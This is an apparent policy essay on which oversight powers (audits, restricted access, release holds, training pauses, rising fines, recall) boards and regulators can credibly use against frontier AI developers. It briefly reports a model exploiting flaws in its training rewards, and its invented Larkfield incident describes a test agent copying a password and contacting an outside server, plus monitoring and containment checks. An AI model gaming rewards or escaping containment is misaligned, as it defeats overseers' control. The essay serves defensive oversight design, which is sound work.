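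Protected reporting by employees is one of the easiest ways to raise *d*. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, accept anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy, and protect complainants from retaliation. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. But all these complaints go to the company, so employees also need a protected way to contact the overseer directly.

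The overseer can also protect the developer's own reports by promising never to fine a company for a danger it reported promptly, and to test a reported model before others in the queue. Earlier testing shortens the suspension, which lowers *C* and therefore the penalty needed to deter concealment. Neither kind of protection helps with a danger nobody inside the company has noticed, so the overseer still has to do some testing of its own.

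## Which intermediate powers are credible?

An intermediate power is credible only if someone has the authority to use it and the developer can comply. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with binding rules on stopping an AI system or service. None of the 40 specifies who may let a system run again, or on what evidence.

Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. In 87% of the incidents where the system was stopped, an institution such as the developer, a court or an agency stopped it. In the rest, a cut-off built into the system did. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but someone would first have had to create the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126) for it.

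For AI agents, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. These figures are rough because two language models did most of the coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and because Perez counted all deepfakes spread through platforms as legal gaps. But frontier developers now run agents in large numbers, so a new legal power may achieve little unless the law also requires developers to build a way to comply.

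### Seven tests

A power is more credible the more of these questions an overseer can answer with a yes:

1. Did a law, charter or contract settle who may use the power before anyone needed it?
2. Can the overseer check compliance without taking the developer's word for it?
3. Can the overseer bear the cost of using it, including the blame if the danger turns out to be small?
4. Can it take effect before the harm does?
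5. Can the overseer reverse it, on terms the developer knows in advance?
6. Would it survive a challenge in court?
7. Would it be hard for an official or a director to misuse?

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was fast, but without published criteria it did badly on several of the other tests. According to Perez, it barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the order affected far more people than its wording covered. The government had pointed to a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked that method.

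A law can provide for both speed and court review, even though the two conflict. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, large developers would have to maintain the ability to shut a model down, cut off an account or block one pattern of use. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after a serious incident. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill's weakness is that it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

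The table gives a verdict on each power. For boards, "now" means directors already hold the power, as OpenAI's safety committee does with releases, or can adopt it by resolution. For regulators, it means at least one regulator has the legal power today, even if it has never used it. Export controls do not count here, because the June order did so badly on the tests.

| Power | Boards | Regulators |
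|---|---|---|
| Compelled information and model access | Now, if directors have technical staff of their own | Now in the EU; new law in the US |
| Directed audit with a deadline for correction | Now | Now in the EU, through an evaluation and required mitigations; new law in the US |
| Closer reporting or standing examiners | Now | New law for permanent examiners |
| Added safeguards | Now | Now in the EU, after an evaluation; new law in the US |
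| Release limited to approved users | Now | Now in the EU; new law in the US |
| Hold on one release | Now | Now in the EU; new law in the US |
| Limits on internal use | Now, if the board makes the authority explicit | New law |
| Pause in a named training run | Now, for weeks rather than months | New law |
| Limit on total training compute | Weak, because rivals carry on | Weak until officials can measure compute reliably |
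| Daily fines | Not available | Weak at a flat rate; credible with a new law that makes them rise |
| Consequences for named officers | Now, through pay and authority | New law |
| Recall of a model the developer hosts | Now | Now in the EU; new law in the US |
| Recall of published weights | Weak | Weak |

### Information, audits and examiners

The power to compel information does well on almost every test. Requesting information takes little effort, an unnecessary request does little damage, and courts are used to reviewing such requests. The power is most needed when developers use models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use doesn't produce the signs that let outsiders observe a public release. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal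 AI Model Use* (2026).

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. An overseer can check many of the answers against a second source. If a developer reports that 200 employees use a model, the access logs should show about 200 accounts. If it reports that the model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the overseer's own staff can run the same tasks on the same version. Without access to the logs and the model, the overseer has only the developer's own account.

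A directed audit adds an obligation to fix what the auditor finds. The overseer chooses the question, gives the auditor access and sets a deadline for the fixes. The auditor then repeats the test. If the developer misses the deadline, it faces the next level of intervention, and nobody has to argue again about whether the problem was serious.

The overseer should also choose the auditor. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which The Decoder describes as a way to stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. A board can get the same protection by hiring the auditor itself instead of leaving the choice to management.

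Standing examiners would suit a field in which good practice is still changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and recommends starting with broad principles and watching closely how developers follow them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models. Examiners fit both arguments because they can look at any project at a company, including one that falls below every threshold.

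Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a team of ten at each would need at most 100 people. The cost would be modest, but it would be harder to find 100 people who understand the work and would accept a government salary.

### Safeguards and approved users

An overseer can often restrict the dangerous part of a model and leave the rest in use. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes restrictions for models that a developer runs on its own computers and offers over the internet. The table lists five of them, with a check that an overseer could run on each.

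| Restriction | How it works | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | Only accounts on a list can reach the model | Compare the logs with the list, and try to get in from an unlisted account |
| Rate limit | The system refuses requests above a set number per hour | Send more than that number |
| Output filter | A separate program blocks dangerous answers | Have skilled testers try to obtain them |
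| Tool limit | The model cannot browse the web, run code or call other programs | Inspect the network settings and try the blocked tools |
| Ban on a use | The contract forbids, for example, controlling a power grid | Review a sample of customers, which is difficult where customers resell access |

Filters need a lot of testing. If a type of attack gets past a filter 1% of the time, 30 attempts have a 26% chance of revealing the weakness, while 300 have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Attackers will also think of methods that the testers did not, so the overseer should repeat the tests after every release.

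O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which preparation makes a restriction less disruptive. A company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour, which makes the model practical for running agents. Criminals and political groups then misuse the agents. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had listed in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit a few months later, after identifying the culprits. Without the list, the company would have had to choose between disrupting emergency services and leaving the agents running.

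Claude Mythos Preview is the best real example of a release limited to approved users. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that the model was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic says it gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. These organisations used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements.

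Anthropic then released its next model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small approved group with some safeguards removed. Claude Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

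A restriction like this is relatively easy for an overseer to impose, because the developer still earns money from the model and the model still does some good. The developer can also widen access gradually and stop if something goes wrong. But the restriction disadvantages people who aren't on the list. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a few testers, it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

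Developers could also abuse their power to choose users. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to favour large customers. A regulator that required restricted access should therefore publish the criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. It should use criteria that the developer can apply, such as membership of a verified organisation, rather than nationality, which the developer may have no record of.

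Restricted access also becomes less secure as the list of approved users grows. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing a password or misusing the model. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 10% with 1,000 users and about 86% with 20,000. Restricted access can give defenders a few months' head start, but an overseer shouldn't rely on it as a permanent safeguard.

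### Holding a release and limiting internal use

A hold on one release is probably the strongest power a board can use with confidence today. It takes effect at once, the board can lift it at any time, and anyone can see whether the model is on sale. Many developers have also set the conditions for a hold themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, lists conditions for halting deployment among the usual contents of such policies. A board is in a stronger position if it enforces the company's own published policy than if it invents a standard during a dispute.

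Deciding when to lift the hold is the hard part. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest that the standard for resuming should be stricter than the one for stopping. Suppose a company must hold a model if testers can get it to complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards on, and the result varies by three percentage points between tests. A model that scored 21% might score 19% on a second attempt without being any safer. If the company must instead get the score below 10% on a wider set of tasks, it is unlikely to succeed by luck or by training the model to refuse only the original tasks.

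Overseers can also prepare before a hold becomes necessary. A Chinese framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. The developer adds protection and oversight near a yellow line, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on release or further development (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

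Limits on internal use are harder for outsiders to check, but OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that they are feasible. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time, resuming some under new controls and requiring changes to others first (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). The company said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, so managers are reluctant to take this step.

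OpenAI also adopted a useful default of pausing when a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who is unsure therefore doesn't need to win an argument to stop a test. In June the default had been to continue, and OpenAI let a suspicious hacking evaluation keep running.

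An overseer could test such controls directly, for example by placing a harmless program in a restricted research system and having it try to contact an outside server. If the attempt succeeds, or if nobody receives an alert, the restriction does not work in practice. A board can order this kind of test now, but most regulators would need a new law with separate provisions for entering the building and restricting what they find there.

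### Pausing training

Developers have shown that they can pause training and start it again. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Perez reports that Anthropic reversed part of Mythos Preview's training in February after discovering that the model was exploiting flaws in its rewards, and that it froze some training environments in April. Anthropic disclosed neither delay until August. No outsider could have checked how complete these pauses were, so the pauses are weaker evidence for a regulator than for a board.

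Large training runs are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. An inspector who knows where the big clusters are can check whether they are running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes measures to locate chips and monitor how companies use them. Perez discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews a licence. Such chips would stop by default, but somebody would still have to judge whether each renewal was safe.

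A limit on total training compute is hard to enforce because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan show, it's hard to define what counts. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run, so 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. But a developer may also use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run or try a technique that doesn't work. If it spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 3 × 10²⁵ on producing the data, it stays below a limit of 10²⁶ only if the operations spent on the data don't count. Pausing a named run avoids most of this problem, because inspectors only have to establish that the run has stopped.

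A pause at one company also does little if its rivals are about to build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model failed, its developer would pause work on it. Other developers would hear about the result and pause work on similar models. The first developer would investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume once the models met a safety standard. The pause could be voluntary, or it could be required by a contract between developers, by separate contracts with a shared auditor, or by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered a promising balance between what was desirable and feasible.

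Competition law is a serious obstacle to pauses that rest on contracts. In the United States, courts can find an agreement between competitors to limit output illegal without considering its purpose, and a pausing contract closely resembles such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a shared auditor more defensible but still risky, since one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A statute that required developers to stop at a specified threshold would largely remove this problem.

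A legal duty would also guard better against abuse. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers use different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A regulator could refuse to extend a pause to other companies until its own staff had reproduced the failed test.

### Fines and named officers

Fines are weak mainly because frontier developers have become so large. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day is about 5% of daily revenue.

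A developer can pay a flat fine and still profit from continuing the violation. If a forbidden release brings in $30 million a day and the fine is $10 million a day, the developer keeps $20 million a day. The pollution studies suggest making the penalty rise while the violation lasts. The table compares the flat fine with one that starts at 5% of daily revenue and doubles every week.

| Week of violation | Flat fine per day | Rising fine per day |
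|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $9 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $18 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $37 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $74 million |
| Total over 28 days | $280 million | $970 million |

Under the rising fine, the forbidden release starts to lose money in the third week. A developer that complies within a few days pays slightly less than it would under the flat rate, so the schedule is no harsher on honest mistakes. A court is also more likely to accept a large fine if the law set out the schedule in advance and the developer could have stopped the fine from growing at any time.

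Rising fines suit violations that clearly end when the developer complies, such as withholding test results. They are a poor defence against a dangerous release, because the harm may come in the first week and a fine does not prevent it. In that case the overseer needs the power to put the release on hold, with fines only as the penalty for ignoring the hold.

Consequences for a named officer can work where a fine on the company doesn't, since a company can pass the cost of a fine on to its shareholders. The law could require the executive who controls releases to certify each safety report after completing a set list of checks. Without required checks, an officer who is liable only for deliberate deception has a reason not to ask questions. If the duty instead falls on a safety manager who cannot stop a release, the company can blame that person for a problem they had no power to prevent.

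Cases against an officer take time because the officer needs a fair hearing, so they suit past misconduct better than immediate danger. Boards can act sooner than regulators by changing the officer's pay or transferring the officer's authority.

### Recall

A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies use could endanger lives. The power to recall a model therefore becomes less credible as more customers rely on the model, unless the overseer has made the developer and its most important customers prepare a substitute.

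Agents are harder to recall than chatbots. Perez identifies six points where somebody could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a customer shuts down the agent's program, somebody can restart it on another server. Perez would let regulators send emergency orders to cloud companies as well as to developers. Each order would name the activity to stop, expire after a short time and state the conditions for resuming. Rehearsing a shutdown before release would show whether these companies could carry it out together.

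Recall fails once a developer has published a model's weights. Anybody can copy the file and run it on a few chips, and *The Closing Window* considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a trained model is gone. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99% of them obey an order to delete the file. The other 100 can still copy and share it, and they are likely to include the people the overseer is most worried about. Filters and rate limits don't help either, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. The overseer therefore has to use its power before the weights are published.

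### An invented incident

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is testing an unreleased model, and a new law has given a regulator the powers listed as missing in the table of verdicts. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, a monitor reports that an agent in a hacking test has copied a password and contacted a server outside the company. Larkfield's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe to test, states that the test system is not connected to the internet.

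| Time | Trigger | Who decides | Step | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after 30 minutes | Staff cannot show that the alarm is false | The engineer on duty | Pause the test | Proof of a false alarm, or a repair |
| Day 1, within 6 hours | The logs confirm outside contact | Larkfield's head of security | Preserve the logs and the exact version of the model; tell the board's safety committee | The end of the investigation |
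| Day 2 | The event contradicts the safety case | Nobody; the law requires it | Report to the regulator within 24 hours | A complete report |
| Day 3 | The report arrives | The regulator's official on duty | Demand records and model access within 48 hours | A complete answer |
| Day 5 | Examiners find the same fault in 40 other workloads | The head of the regulator | Provisional order for 7 days: the model may not run code on the affected systems | An outside test that finds no way out |
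| Day 11 | The order will soon expire and the repair is unfinished | A judge | Extend the order by 21 days | The same test |
| Day 20 | Testers fail to escape in 300 attempts | The regulator | Let workloads resume in four groups, three days apart | No new alarm in any group |
| Day 32 | All the workloads are running safely | The safety committee, with the regulator's agreement | Release the model to 50 approved organisations | 30 days without serious misuse |
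| Day 62 | The trial has gone well | The safety committee | General release | |

Larkfield preserves evidence before anyone tries to explain the event, as *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends. Its duty to report comes from *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's safety case. This definition would cover early signs of trouble, such as an unexplained message board. The 24-hour deadline is shorter than the five days that, according to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

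The regulator gives no warning on day 5 because 40 other workloads could fail in the same way while Larkfield considers its reply. But the order is narrow. Employees can still use the model to write and analyse documents, and safety researchers can study it as long as it doesn't run code. A judge hears the evidence within a week, so a mistake wouldn't affect either side for long.

On day 8, examiners discover that a manager left two earlier alarms out of the report. The regulator responds to this separately, sending in an auditor for six months and opening a case against the manager. The board transfers the manager's authority over safety reports to a colleague until the hearing. These measures end after two clean audits, even if the network is repaired sooner. If the report had been complete, Larkfield would have faced the same restriction on the model but no penalty.

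If Larkfield refused to hand over its records on day 5, the rising fine would begin and the provisional order would cover all internal use, because the regulator could no longer tell which uses were safe. If the agent had copied the model's weights to the outside server, the regulator would skip most of these steps and ask cloud companies to find and shut down any copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracking down such a system could be effectively impossible.

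The alarm might also be false. If Larkfield's staff found on day 2 that the outside server belonged to the company and somebody had mislabelled it, they would correct the label, tell the regulator and restart the test. They would have lost about a day's work on one experiment.
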